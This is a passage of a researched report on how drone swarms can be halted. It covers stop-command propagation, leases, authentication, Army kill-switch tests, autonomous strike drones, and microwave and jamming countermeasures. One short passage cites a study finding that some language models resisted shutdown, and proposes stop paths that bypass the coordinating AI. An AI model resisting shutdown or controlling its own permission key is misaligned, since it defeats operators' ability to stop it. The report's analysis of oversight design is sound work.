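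Lost messages slow the spread of a stop command but do not prevent it. If each message gets through with probability *p*, *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* (Doerr and Kostrygin, 2023) gives the expected number of rounds to reach all *N* drones as log₁₊ₚ *N* + (1/*p*) ln *N*, plus or minus a constant. Leaving out the constant, 100 drones would take about 21 rounds if half the messages are lost and 94 if nine in ten are. The paper also shows that the probability of exceeding the expected number falls exponentially with the number of extra rounds.

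The order spreads faster if drones without it also request it. When every drone contacts another at random each round and the order can pass in either direction, the formula in the same paper gives about six rounds for 100 drones with no message loss. But a drone has no way to detect that a stop order is on its way, so it would have to send requests at regular intervals throughout the flight.

A drone in a real mesh can directly reach only the drones within radio range, but one transmission can reach all of them. Each drone can rebroadcast the stop order the first time it receives it. *Towards Communication-Efficient Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2024) analyses this method, called flooding, and finds that the time it takes depends on the number of hops across the network. *Diameter and broadcast time of random geometric graphs in arbitrary dimensions* (Friedrich, Sauerwald and Stauffer, 2013) shows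 that in two dimensions the number of hops grows with the square root of the number of drones, *N*, if their spacing and radio range stay the same.

In the square-kilometre example, the diagonal is 1.41 kilometres, so an order from one corner needs at least eight hops to reach the opposite corner, and probably a few more because the drones are not in a straight line. A fleet of 10,000 drones at the same spacing would need at least 71 hops, although the idealised formula gives only about 23 rounds.

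Even so, the delay is short. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes a swarm of 50 drones that broadcast their positions ten times a second. If the drones relayed a stop order at that rate, ten hops would take about a second, or two seconds if half the messages were lost. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in two seconds.

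### Drones that the order does not reach

A more serious problem is a drone that has no path to the rest. A large connected group can form above the percolation threshold, but a complete halt has to include every drone. In a random layout where drones have an average of *μ* neighbours in range, the chance that a drone has none is e^(−*μ*). With an average of six neighbours, about one in four fleets of 100 drones would contain such a drone. With an average of three, a fleet of 100 would contain about five. Repeating the order makes up for randomly lost messages on a working link, but cannot carry the order across a gap wider than the radio range. Repetition may still help an isolated drone, because a moving drone can come back into range.

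The experiment by Chung's team at the US Naval Postgraduate School shows how a real network can split. Each drone sent ten position messages per second, and the researchers recorded how many reached each of the other drones. Before launch, six to ten usually arrived each second. After 25 drones had taken off, almost no messages passed between those in the air and those on the ground. When all 50 were flying, in two groups of 25 some distance apart, the links between the groups were weaker than those within them but still carried some messages.

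A drone that has landed can relay little to drones still flying, so an order that stops the nearest drones first could cut off the more distant ones. Each drone should therefore pass on the order before carrying it out. A controlled landing from 100 metres at 2 metres per second takes 50 seconds, which is enough time to repeat the order many times. A command that cuts the motors immediately leaves much less time to relay it.

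The network can also fail to handle a larger fleet. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in a swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A field experiment exposed scaling problems in the team's original network. The team used what it learned to run larger swarms later, including in a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

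Chung and colleagues sent ordinary commands to many or all of their drones in a single broadcast, but gave each drone two more radio links reserved for debugging and emergencies. When one drone behaved strangely during the flight, the team took it out of the formation and landed it manually. Such links bypass the mesh, so they are valuable for stopping one faulty drone, but they are much less practical if 50 drones need a pilot at once.

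### The arithmetic of stopping every drone

Suppose each drone carries out a stop order with probability *q*, counting everything from receiving the order to landing. If the drones fail independently, the chance that all *N* stop is *q*^*N*.

| Reliability of each drone | Chance that all 100 stop | Chance that all 1,000 stop |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
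| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% |

US test ranges require flight termination systems to be 99.9% reliable. In a swarm, that reliability would leave on average one drone in 1,000 still flying, or about 34 of the 33,615 that flew over Dujiangyan. How much this matters depends on what the remaining drones can do. A light-show drone with a nearly empty battery will soon come down, but one armed drone could still kill someone.

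It is also hard to prove that a drone is this reliable. To show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 successful stops in a row. Showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. Manufacturers can test the parts separately and combine the results, but combining them requires assumptions about how the parts fail.

A second stop path adds most when it has its own power, radio and electronics, as in the separate board that Borghoff and colleagues propose. If two paths each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000 attempts, so the drone can be stopped 99.99% of the time. If a tenth of each path's failures instead come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, both fail about once in 900 attempts, and reliability is only 99.9%.

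Independent failures are even less plausible across a fleet, because the drones may run the same software, use the same keys and depend on the same satellite signals. The jamming in Hong Kong brought down 46 show drones together because they all relied on GPS. One drone's position error can also cause another to crash, and Yao and colleagues found that these knock-on collisions were more common in larger swarms in their simulations.

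Drones that share a fault can all fail at once. Suppose the only possible fault is a software update that has a 0.1% chance of making the whole fleet ignore the stop order. Each drone is still 99.9% reliable, and the chance that all 100 stop rises from the 90% in the table to 99.9%, but a failure leaves all 100 in the air. Sending a second team to catch one stray drone would no longer help. The owner would need a way to stop the fleet without relying on the faulty software.

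### Why silence proves nothing

After sending a stop order, the operator wants to know whether it arrived. Computer scientists describe the difficulty of confirming this as the two generals problem. In it, two armies camp on hills on either side of an enemy valley. They can win only by attacking at the same time, but their messengers have to cross the valley, where the enemy may catch them.

If one general sends "attack at dawn", he cannot know whether the message arrived, so he waits for a reply. The other general cannot know whether his reply arrived, so he wants a reply to it. No number of messages solves this. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack with the fewest possible messages. It would have to work even if the last messenger were caught, so the last message would be unnecessary and the plan would not have used the fewest possible.

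A stop order is easier to coordinate than a joint attack, because each drone can land without knowing whether the operator or the other drones are ready. A genuine acknowledgement proves that the order arrived, but no method can guarantee that the operator will receive one over an unreliable link. If none arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the order was lost or the drone received it and its reply was lost.

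If each order and each reply has a 90% chance of getting through, then out of 100 drones, on average 81 receive the order and confirm it, nine receive it but their replies are lost, and ten never receive it. The operator sees 19 silent drones and cannot tell which ten are still flying normally. After three attempts, the average number of silent drones falls below one if the losses are independent, but never reaches zero. An acknowledgement proves only that the drone received the order, so the operator still needs evidence that it landed.

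Drones could help with the count by building a common list of which ones have received a stop order. *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments* (Davis, Chung and colleagues, 2016) presents two algorithms for sharing information reliably throughout a large swarm, and drones could use a method of this kind to build the list. The list would not show why a drone is missing from it.

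Some swarms would be harder to stop because they are designed to send few messages. *Agent swarms* (Kinsler, Holman and colleagues, 2023) models a group whose members keep their messages to a minimum, for example to avoid detection. A member learns nothing by sending a message and exposes itself to risk, but if all of them stay silent, the swarm cannot act together. The paper finds that a member can save messages by no longer contacting others that take too long to reply. This is sensible for ordinary messages, but a stop command has to be sent repeatedly to drones that have stopped answering.

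### Stop command or renewed permission

Renewed permission avoids much of this uncertainty. The operator does not need a reply, because every drone with a working timer begins to land once its last permission expires. Computer scientists call this kind of expiring permission a lease.

| Situation | Stop command | Renewed permission |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | Drones can begin landing within seconds | Drones fly until their permission expires |
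| The link fails | The order does not arrive | Drones land when their permission expires |
| Someone jams the link | The jammer can prevent a stop | The jammer can ground the fleet |
| Someone steals the key | The thief can ground the fleet | The thief can keep the fleet flying |
| The operator is unable to act | The fleet carries on | The fleet lands, unless permission renews automatically |

A short permission limits how far the drones fly after the operator decides to stop them, but makes accidental landings more likely. Suppose the operator renews a 60-second permission every ten seconds during a half-hour flight. A drone lands by mistake only if it misses six renewals in a row. If 90% of messages get through, the chance that at least one of 100 drones lands by mistake is under 2%. If only half get through, about three-quarters of the drones do.

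Renewing the permission every second instead makes accidental landings very rare even with half the messages lost, because a drone would land only after missing 60 in a row. The remaining cause is anything that blocks messages for a minute or more, such as a hill or a jammer.

A delivery or light-show company may accept having its fleet grounded occasionally, provided that the drones have somewhere safe to land. An army has more reason to object, since an enemy could ground its fleet with a jammer and perhaps capture it. The army might choose a longer permission, which would give the drones time to fly through a jammed area but would also let a faulty fleet fly for longer before its owner could be sure of stopping it.

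An owner can use a stop command for speed and an expiring permission as the fallback. In a mesh, drones should be able to pass a permission on, but none should be able to issue or extend one. Otherwise a group cut off from its owner could keep renewing its own permission until its batteries ran out. The reliability arithmetic above also applies here, because every timer has to work.

### Genuine orders, stolen keys and false stops

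An attacker could easily ground a fleet that obeyed any stop message. Authentication lets a drone check that an order comes from someone who holds a particular secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and sends the code with the message. If anyone changes the message, the code no longer matches, and the drone rejects the order.

Encrypting and authenticating messages takes some computing power and radio capacity. Thompson (2016), in *Confidential and authenticated communications in a large fixed-wing UAV swarm*, measured how several methods of doing this affected the network and processors, using the architecture of the Naval Postgraduate School's 50-drone swarm. He recommended the ChaCha20-Poly1305 method for swarms that do not handle classified data.

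If all drones use the same secret key, someone who captures one and extracts the key can send false orders to the whole fleet. Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues (2017), in *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones*, note that some earlier security schemes did not address captured drones. They describe a proposal to give each drone a secure element, a chip that protects keys even from someone holding the drone. Digital signatures offer further protection because the owner signs orders with a private key kept on the ground, and each drone carries only a public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.

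A valid code or signature does not show that an order is recent. An attacker could record a genuine stop order and replay it the next day, or replay old permissions to keep a fleet flying. Each message therefore needs a number or a time that the drone can check, and a drone relying on the time needs a trustworthy clock.

Authentication also does not guarantee that a relay passes the order on. A drone under an intruder's control could silently drop it, so the order needs to travel by several routes. Nor can authentication show that an honest sender's information is correct. In the attack that Yao and colleagues simulated, the drone with the false GPS position reported that position in a genuine message.

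How strictly drones should check a stop order depends on the harm each kind of mistake could do. A false stop can drop a delivery fleet onto roads and roofs, while rejecting a real one can leave a dangerous fleet in the air. An owner might give several people keys that can each stop the fleet, but require two of those people to approve a restart. Having more keys makes a quick stop more likely, but it also makes it more likely that someone steals one and uses it for a false stop.

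The owner also loses control if the only copy of the key disappears, because the drones will then reject the owner's stop order like anyone else's. A backup copy prevents that, but it too needs protection. The permission key has to stay on equipment that the coordinating AI cannot use, just as the AI must not control the transmitter of a permission tone.

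## Controlled tests of swarms and their kill switches

In 2019 the US Army Research Laboratory built a kill switch that shares no battery, radio or processor with the drone it stops. The laboratory's engineers were preparing to fly several drones at once at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland for research on guiding munitions. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes how the device works and how it performed in ground tests.

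The laboratory's rules required an operator and a safety observer for each drone, so eight drones would have needed 16 people. Even then, an operator might not be able to tell which of several similar drones had gone wrong, and more than one might go wrong at once. The engineers wanted one person to be able to stop a single drone or all of them. They accepted that a stopped drone would crash, because one that flew off the range could injure someone or be taken by someone who should not have it.

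### How the Army's kill switch works

Each drone carries an air unit made up of a hobbyist's microcontroller, a radio, a battery and a relay (a switch that the microcontroller can open or close). The relay sits in the wire that supplies power to the flight controller. When a kill command arrives, the microcontroller opens the relay and the flight controller loses power, whatever its software is doing.

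The ground station is a weatherproof case with eight numbered switches, one per drone, and two more that kill or revive all the drones together. The kill-all switch overrides the rest. The operator can use a numbered switch to kill a faulty drone, but has to crash the whole fleet if they can't tell which drone is faulty.

The ground station broadcasts a heartbeat request every 0.15 seconds, and each air unit answers with its number. If a unit misses 15 requests in a row (2.25 seconds), its light on the panel goes out. The ground station repeats kill commands at the same rate while a switch is on, and a second light comes on when the drone confirms the kill.

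If an air unit loses its battery or its link, the relay stays closed and the drone keeps flying. Marshall and Everson chose this design so that a fault in the kill switch could not crash a working drone.

### Tests on the bench and in a field

In a bench test, the engineers ran all eight air units at once, with small lamps in place of the relays. Every kill command took effect within a fraction of a second, even when they flipped several switches together. When all eight units replied at the same time, the ground radio could not process every message in one cycle, so some confirmation lights changed late.

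More seriously, the radio had crashed when using its built-in message format. Messages in that format are 19 bytes long, and the radio's memory holds 20 of them. When 21 arrived at once, the radio stopped working until someone switched it off and on again. The engineers cut each message to one byte, which made a crash less likely, and recommended a different radio for any fleet of more than eight drones. In a large fleet, a kill-all command could produce a similar burst of messages, because every drone that obeys also replies.

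The field tests used three air units. In the first test, two controlled lamps 28 metres from the ground station. The third sat on a real drone 7 metres away, which stayed on the ground with its rotors spinning. The drone's flight controller lost power within a fraction of a second, but the rotors kept turning for about another 2.5 seconds because the speed controllers that drive the motors have their own power supply.

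In the second test, all three units controlled lamps, and the engineers drove one unit 664 metres away in a truck. The link dropped several times, for less than a few seconds each time, but the drops stopped after they adjusted the ground station's antenna. They expected better reception from a drone in the air but did not test this. The manufacturer rates the radio's range at 28 kilometres with a clear line of sight.

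No drone flew in any of these tests. They show that the switch works electrically at a modest distance, but not how it would perform with several drones moving and turning in the air. The tests also included far fewer kills than the roughly 3,000 consecutive successful stops needed to show 99.9% reliability.

### How it meets the six conditions

The first condition for a halt is that the order reaches every drone. Repeating the order helps. Even if half the kill messages were lost at random, the chance that any of eight drones would miss all of them for two seconds is only about 0.1%. But repetition doesn't help a drone that is behind a hill or out of range, and the air units do not relay commands for one another. The radios could form a mesh, but Marshall and Everson left that for future work.

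These drones may also accept forged kill commands. A one-byte message has no room for an authentication code, so any protection against forgery would have to come from the radio's own encryption. The engineers made the air unit read its number only at startup, so that a drone will not begin responding to another drone's kill switch if vibration changes the setting in flight.

The system does best on the third condition, that the stop path not run through the part that has failed. The stop command gets through even if the flight controller crashes or the swarm program doesn't follow orders. But the stop path depends on a single ground station, which runs on mains power. If the power goes out, the drones keep flying and nobody can use the kill switch.

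The fourth condition, a safe result, holds only over empty ground. A drone flying at 15 metres per second and a height of 100 metres could travel 38 metres while its rotors run down and another 68 metres during a fall of four and a half seconds, if air resistance is ignored. People would therefore have to stay more than 100 metres from the flight path. The operator cannot reverse the shutdown during the fall, because the flight controller restarts with its motors disarmed. Marshall and Everson list a soft kill, with a controlled landing, as future work.

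The system only partly meets the fifth condition, confirmation. The light shows that the relay has opened, but not that the drone has reached the ground. In a busy cycle, the ground radio might pick up only four of eight replies, apparently at random. At that rate, the chance of missing a particular drone's reply 15 cycles in a row is about 1 in 33,000, so confirmations from drones within range will probably arrive late but are unlikely to be lost. A dark heartbeat light is as ambiguous as any other missing signal, and may mean only that the air unit has failed.

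The sixth condition is that the fleet cannot restart. To prevent a restart, the relay stays open until the operator sends the revive command. Restoring power does not make a drone take off, because its motors are still disarmed. But the revive command goes to every drone, so reviving a single drone briefly restores power to all of them, until the numbered switches cut off the others again.

The most debatable choice is to let a drone keep flying when its link fails. The board that Borghoff and colleagues propose instead stops a drone that no longer receives its radio tone. The gaps in the truck test show why the Army's engineers might have hesitated to do the same. If the air unit had cut the power after a second of silence, a badly angled antenna could have crashed a healthy drone. A longer time limit would make mistaken shutdowns rarer, and a controlled landing would make them less damaging,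 so renewed permission suits a soft kill much better than a hard one.

### Two newer designs

*SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source set of tools, developed by researchers in Lausanne and Hong Kong, for building and flying research swarms. Each drone has a built-in soft kill, a program called a safety node that orders a landing if the drone leaves a permitted zone or its position estimate becomes too uncertain. The flight controller handles low batteries separately.

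The safety node needs no order from the ground, so it can act when the radio link is down. But it appears to run on the same onboard computer as the flight planning software, so a crash of that computer could disable both. It also responds only to the two problems its designers chose. If a swarm followed a wrong instruction inside the permitted zone, with low uncertainty in every drone's position estimate, the safety node would not intervene.

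Toumieh and colleagues flew six drones in an 8-by-8-metre indoor arena for about two hours in total, and four drones among obstacles for half an hour, without a collision. The drones reached nearly 5 metres per second. At that speed, and with the maximum acceleration the researchers allowed, a drone needs at least 1.25 metres to stop, so the edge of the permitted zone has to be well inside the walls. The paper reports no test in which the researchers deliberately triggered the safety node.

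These drones plan their own paths, but they depend on a central computer for position data from cameras around the arena. If that computer failed, each drone's estimate of its position would become increasingly uncertain, which should trigger the safety node. The whole fleet would then land without anyone sending a stop order.

An outdoor swarm would not have such a convenient central dependency. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for search and rescue by drones over about 10 kilograms. "Fail-operational" means the mission continues after a part, or a whole drone, fails. The design puts the coordination software on one computer and the essential flight functions on another, with a separate safety monitor that can overrule the coordination software.

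The monitor follows fixed rules. It limits the drone's speed if a motor is faulty or the battery voltage is too low, and orders a landing if satellite positioning becomes unreliable. It sends the drone back to base if the drone stops receiving the mesh network's heartbeat signal, and puts the drone into a safe state if the coordination software crashes.

The monitor also reports the condition of the drone's navigation, propulsion and communication to the rest of the swarm, rating each as nominal, degraded or failed. The paper follows an imaginary six-rotor drone that loses 40% of the thrust from one motor:

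1. Within 50 milliseconds, the monitor detects the fault.
2. By 100 milliseconds, it has limited the drone's speed and switched the flight controls to a setting that works around the weak motor.
3. By 200 milliseconds, the drone has told the others that its propulsion is degraded.
4. By 500 milliseconds, they have agreed to divide its search area among themselves, and the damaged drone becomes a radio relay.

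Giacomossi and colleagues have not built or flown this system. Their main evidence is a calculation of how often a drone would crash out of control, for which they set a limit of one crash in ten million flight hours. The expected number per hour is roughly

*λ*(crash) = *λ*(computer) × (1 − *C*) + *λ*(monitor)

where *λ*(computer) is the rate of dangerous flight computer faults, *C* the share of them that the monitor catches, and *λ*(monitor) the rate at which the monitor itself fails undetected. They assume 10⁻⁴ for the first rate and 10⁻⁸ for the second. To stay below 10⁻⁷, the monitor must then catch more than 99.91% of the faults. The result also assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, which would not hold if they shared a power supply.

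The paper puts the chance of a second dangerous fault while a damaged drone flies home at up to 1.7 in 100,000 and wrongly calls this below the limit, when it is about 170 times higher. But this risk arises only after a first fault, so crashes from this cause stay under the limit as long as a drone has a first fault less often than about once every 170 flight hours.

| | Army kill switch | SwarmNxt safety node | Fail-operational design |
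|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person flips a switch | The drone leaves its zone or is unsure of its position | A fault in the drone or its coordination software |
| Where it runs | Separate battery, radio and processor | Apparently the drone's main onboard computer | A separate safety monitor |
| Response | Crash | Landing | Slower flight, return or landing |
| If the ground link fails | The drone flies on | The drone loses its position data and should land | The swarm replans and carries on |
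| Evidence | Tests on the ground | Flights, but no reported test of the node | Calculation |

### Designing to continue and designing to stop

Under the fail-operational design, a drone that loses its link to the mesh flies home, but drones that lose only the ground station make a new plan and continue the mission. This is sensible for search and rescue, because a broken radio on the ground should not end the search for a missing person. But it also means that the swarm stays in the air on heartbeat signals from its own drones, even when their owner has lost contact.

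Stopping the drones one at a time might not end the mission. The coordination software treats a drone that an operator has landed much like one that has broken down, and gives its work to the others. The operator therefore needs a command that ends the mission for the whole fleet, and the drones need to distinguish that command from a report that one of them has failed.

The paper's list of critical hazards includes collisions, crashes, a lost control link and an intruder taking over the swarm, but not a swarm that continues after its rightful operator orders it to stop. The paper also accounts for the fact that stopping by mistake can be dangerous, since it classes an unnecessary intervention by the monitor as just as hazardous as a missed fault.

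The two aims are compatible in principle. The monitor already sends a drone home when mesh communication stops, and designers could add a rule that lands the drone when the owner's permission expires. The swarm could then replace failed members and work through short interruptions, but it could not keep operating after the permission expired.

The design also gives each drone its own altitude for the flight home, so that drones returning together do not collide. With 5 metres between levels, only about 24 drones could return at once below 120 metres, a common legal ceiling for small drones. A larger fleet would have to return in groups or land where it is.

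### Swarms that lose members

In the best-known demonstration of a swarm coping with changes in its membership, three US Navy fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California, in October 2016. The Pentagon announced the results the following January. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz, the drones made decisions together without a leader and adapted as some joined the group and others left. An opponent therefore could not have stopped the swarm by destroying a leader. The site does not report how many drones the swarm could have lost before its coordination failed.

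DARPA's OFFSET programme, in which one team had to deal with the network problems described earlier, tested larger groups that combined drones with small ground vehicles. According to Centrum.cz, the agency's December 2021 account of the final experiment describes two test systems operating together with more than 300 machines in total. Operators controlled them with tablets, phones, and virtual and augmented reality displays. The experiment was mainly about how a few people can direct many robots, which also matters for stopping a swarm because nobody can land 300 machines individually in an emergency.

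In both demonstrations, robots were either present or absent, but a robot that has partly failed can cause more trouble than one that is absent. For *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Alan Winfield introduced faults into a swarm of small ground robots that had to move towards a beacon while staying together. The group's movement arose from how each robot reacted to the others.

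The other robots could leave behind one that had failed completely. But a robot that lost only its motors still signalled to its neighbours, so they treated it as an active member and tried to stay close to it, and this could hold back the group. A larger swarm is likely to contain more such robots at any moment, and Bjerknes and Winfield found that with the worst partial failures, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew.

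A badly designed kill switch could cause the same kind of partial failure. If it stops a drone's motors but leaves its swarm radio running, the drone keeps broadcasting its position from the ground. Its neighbours, following their cohesion rule, may then fly towards it. This might slow the swarm down, but the other drones would still be flying, possibly close together and lower than planned. A stopped drone should therefore signal that it has stopped, and the others should leave it out of their calculations.

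Newer work has overtaken these tests. To handle partial failure, Giacomossi and colleagues propose health reports that would let the swarm detect a damaged drone and give it a task it could still do, though this exists only on paper. SwarmNxt's drones map obstacles with their own cameras and plan routes around them. Control of large groups has also moved from research agencies to ordinary army units. In 2025 the Swedish Armed Forces announced a system, developed with Saab in 12 months, that lets one operator control up to 100 drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech*. An infantry regiment in Falun was to receive it first. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the army demonstrated the technology at its Arctic Strike 25 exercise.

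These accounts mostly cover how well the swarms work, and none describes a trial in which someone ordered a large airborne swarm to stop, counted the drones that came down and searched for the rest. There is therefore stronger evidence that swarms can keep operating after losses than that their owners can halt them.

### The Swedish test of onboard target selection

Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a January 2026 demonstration in Sweden in which a drone chose and attacked a target using only its own computer. The drone was a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target, from BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. It searched the area for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle first among the vehicles it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The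 mission took less than 320 seconds.

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone still relied on a map that people had drawn. People had also set the mission's limits, according to Tom's Hardware, and a pilot stood by to take over.

Tom's Hardware adds that the drone did not need communication to complete the mission, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says it can adjust its flight path without continuous radio links. A standby pilot needs a working link to take over, so under heavy jamming the drone could finish its attack with the pilot unable to intervene.

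Even with a good link, if the search took 200 seconds, the pilot would have had less than two minutes to see which vehicle the drone had chosen, judge whether it was the right one and take over. One pilot might manage that for one drone, but if 20 drones chose targets at about the same moment, a standby pilot would have about six seconds for each.

Scaleout designs its systems to work through interruptions. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test at Karlskoga, at −18 °C, in which a drone pursued targets with no operator in the loop. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate test. If the drone lost sight of a target, it flew to where it had last seen the target and resumed the pursuit there. The company calls coordination between several such drones the "logical next step", so this test covered only a single drone's autonomy.

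In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, also described by Tom's Hardware, the company ran two computers on the ground under control software in the cloud, then cut one of them off completely. The isolated computer kept recognising objects at full speed and stored its results. When the connection returned, it sent its heartbeat first, then urgent alerts. A stop command sent from the cloud during the gap could not have arrived before the connection returned, so a drone built this way would need its own time limit to stop any sooner.

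The Swedish drones used small vision models, but armed forces also want language models to pass orders to swarms. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Palisade Research, 2025) found that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests. A stop command should therefore not pass through the model that coordinates the fleet. In a system like the Pentagon's orchestrator, the operator would need a separate switch and radio that can land the drones even if the model does not act on a spoken order to stop.

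## Trials of stopping a swarm from outside

If a fleet belongs to someone else, or its own shutdown system has failed, the only ways to stop it are to interfere with its radio and navigation, damage its electronics or shoot it down. None of these requires the drones to accept an order, but each works on only one layer of the swarm. Drones that don't need that layer, or that stay out of range, keep flying.

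| Method | Layer it attacks | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the data link | Radio contact with the operator or between drones | Drones that can finish the task alone, or that trail a fibre-optic cable |
| Disrupting satellite navigation | The drone's knowledge of its position | Drones that navigate by camera, inertial sensors or a stored map |
| High-power microwaves | The electronics of every drone in the beam | Drones out of range, behind buildings or well shielded |
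| Lasers | One airframe at a time | Drones hidden by fog or buildings, and those the laser has no time for |
| Guns and interceptor drones | One airframe at a time | Drones left over when the ammunition runs out |

### Jamming and false positions

A jammer drowns out a drone's incoming signals. A drone that loses its data link this way falls back on its lost-link behaviour. Army Recognition's *US Army demonstrates Epirus Leonidas electromagnetic weapon to neutralize 49 drones simultaneously* states that jamming has no effect on autonomous drones or those linked by fibre-optic cable, both of which have flown in Ukraine.

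Jamming a mesh network also takes more power than jamming the link to an operator, because the drones are close together and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If all the antennas are alike, a jammer 2 kilometres from the swarm can match the signal of an operator 4 kilometres away with a quarter of the operator's power. To match the signal between drones 100 metres apart, it needs 400 times a drone's power. A moderately strong jammer could therefore cut the swarm off from its operator while the drones continued to coordinate with one another.

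Opponents also adapt. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that jammers become less useful once the enemy realises what they are doing.

Disrupting satellite navigation can bring down a whole fleet that depends on it, as happened in Hong Kong. It works much less well on drones that check their position against the ground below, and it also affects nearby aircraft, ships and phones that use the same satellites.

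### How microwaves disable a drone

A high-power microwave weapon attacks the electronics that run the swarm's software. Spider's Web's *Nowa broń dosłownie usmaży drony. Testują mikrofalową tarczę* (2026) describes how the weapon's short, intense pulses enter a drone through antennas, wiring, sensors and gaps in the casing. The pulses cause surges of voltage and current that can damage the flight controller, satellite receiver, data link and motor-drive circuits. This effect doesn't depend on whether the drone has a radio link or who controls it.

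According to RF Globalnet (2025), the pulse can force a reboot, briefly cut communication, lock the processor or, with enough energy, burn out components, though shielded or military-grade electronics may resist it entirely. A reboot would probably crash a quadcopter, but a fixed-wing drone might glide until its controls came back. A drone that has only rebooted may be able to fly again if it lands undamaged, so someone still has to collect it.

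Range is the main limitation. The power reaching each square metre of the target is

*S* = *PG* / 4π*R*²

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* how strongly the antenna concentrates it in one direction, and *R* the distance. Indian Defense News' *DRDO's Microwave Weapon Targets Drone Swarms At One-Kilometre Range, Eyes Five-Kilometre Extension* (2026) reports that an Indian weapon has disabled small quadcopters at up to 1 kilometre and that its developers want to reach 5 kilometres by the end of 2026. To have the same effect at five times the distance, they would need 25 times the power, a more tightly focused beam or some combination of the two.

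### The British trials

In April 2025 the British government announced that soldiers had brought down drone swarms with a radio-frequency weapon, which works on the same principle. *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, published by the military's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment & Support, says that the 106 Regiment Royal Artillery tested the weapon at a range in West Wales. The weapon was a demonstrator built by a consortium led by Thales UK. The soldiers defeated two swarms in a single engagement and disabled more than 100 drones over all the trials. Defence Equipment & Support says the weapon can reach up to 1 kilometre and works against drones that cannot be jammed.

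The larger figure is a running total and, as Centrum.cz points out, does not mean that one shot brought down 100 drones. The official account does not give the number of drones in each swarm, their distance from the weapon or the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. It also does not mention shielding or whether the drones tried to evade the weapon. A sergeant who operated the weapon called it easy to use but said its range and power could improve.

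### American trials and a maker's claim

In February 2024, the US Army issued a microwave weapon designed for use against swarms to a unit for the first time. The unit fired it in the Philippines on 28 April 2025, in its first test in a tropical climate. In *U.S. Army conducts live-fire test of High-Powered Microwave for exercise Balikatan 2025*, Sandall (2025), an officer in the unit, quotes the battery's commander as saying the test showed that his soldiers could defeat drone swarms, but gives no number of drones, distance or success rate. The soldiers also used a second system that can disable drones by itself, so the result doesn't show how much the microwaves contributed.

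The largest claim comes from Epirus, which makes the Leonidas microwave weapon. Epirus (2025) says Leonidas disabled all 61 drones it faced at Camp Atterbury in Indiana on 26 August 2025, 49 of them with a single pulse. In another scenario, an audience member chose one of two drones flying close together, and the weapon brought down only that one. The weapon also stopped two groups of three drones approaching from opposite directions, but it had to turn its beam from one group to the other.

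Drones hit by the same pulse are not independent tests, so the relevant sample is the seven separate engagements the company describes. Seven successes out of seven show, with 95% confidence, only that the weapon works at least 65% of the time. If all 61 drones had been independent tests, a perfect score would have shown that it works at least 95% of the time.

The conditions also favoured the weapon. The drones flew into a prepared fire zone in planned scenarios, and Epirus says it held the event within the site's range restrictions and "optimized for in-person viewing". It does not give the distance or say whether the drones had any shielding. Epirus invited the audience, mostly from the US government and allied countries. Axios said it was the only news organisation there, according to Unmanned Airspace.

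At White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2026, the Army fired a prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones, and all 12 fell. Scoles describes the demonstration in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*. The demonstration is better evidence than a company's press release because the weapon was the Army's own prototype. But it was a display for a senior visitor, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and it involved 12 drones, compared with the fleet of 100 in the earlier examples.

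ThinKom, a maker of satellite antennas, has fitted a microwave weapon to a pickup truck, and the Army tried it during an exercise at three sites. Spider's Web reports that the weapon's radar can track about a thousand objects at once, but this is weak evidence of how many it can disable. Focus' *Армія США показала мікрохвильову гармату ThinKom проти дронів* found no published figure for the weapon's range and no footage of the results.

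CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025) argues that American trials often use poor imitations of enemy drones and test electromagnetic weapons unrealistically, which gives the Pentagon false confidence in its prototypes. It still considers microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. Both views fit the evidence. The trials show that one pulse can bring down many ordinary drones at a range their organisers chose, but no published trial has included an opponent who changes the drones or the tactics afterwards.

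Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, similarly says that "the science works" but that the military still has to learn how to use these weapons on a working base (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push*). The task force plans a year of trials with ordinary service members running the equipment, and a contest between commercial systems in Arizona in December 2026. On 5 October, the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers for the year-long trials (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

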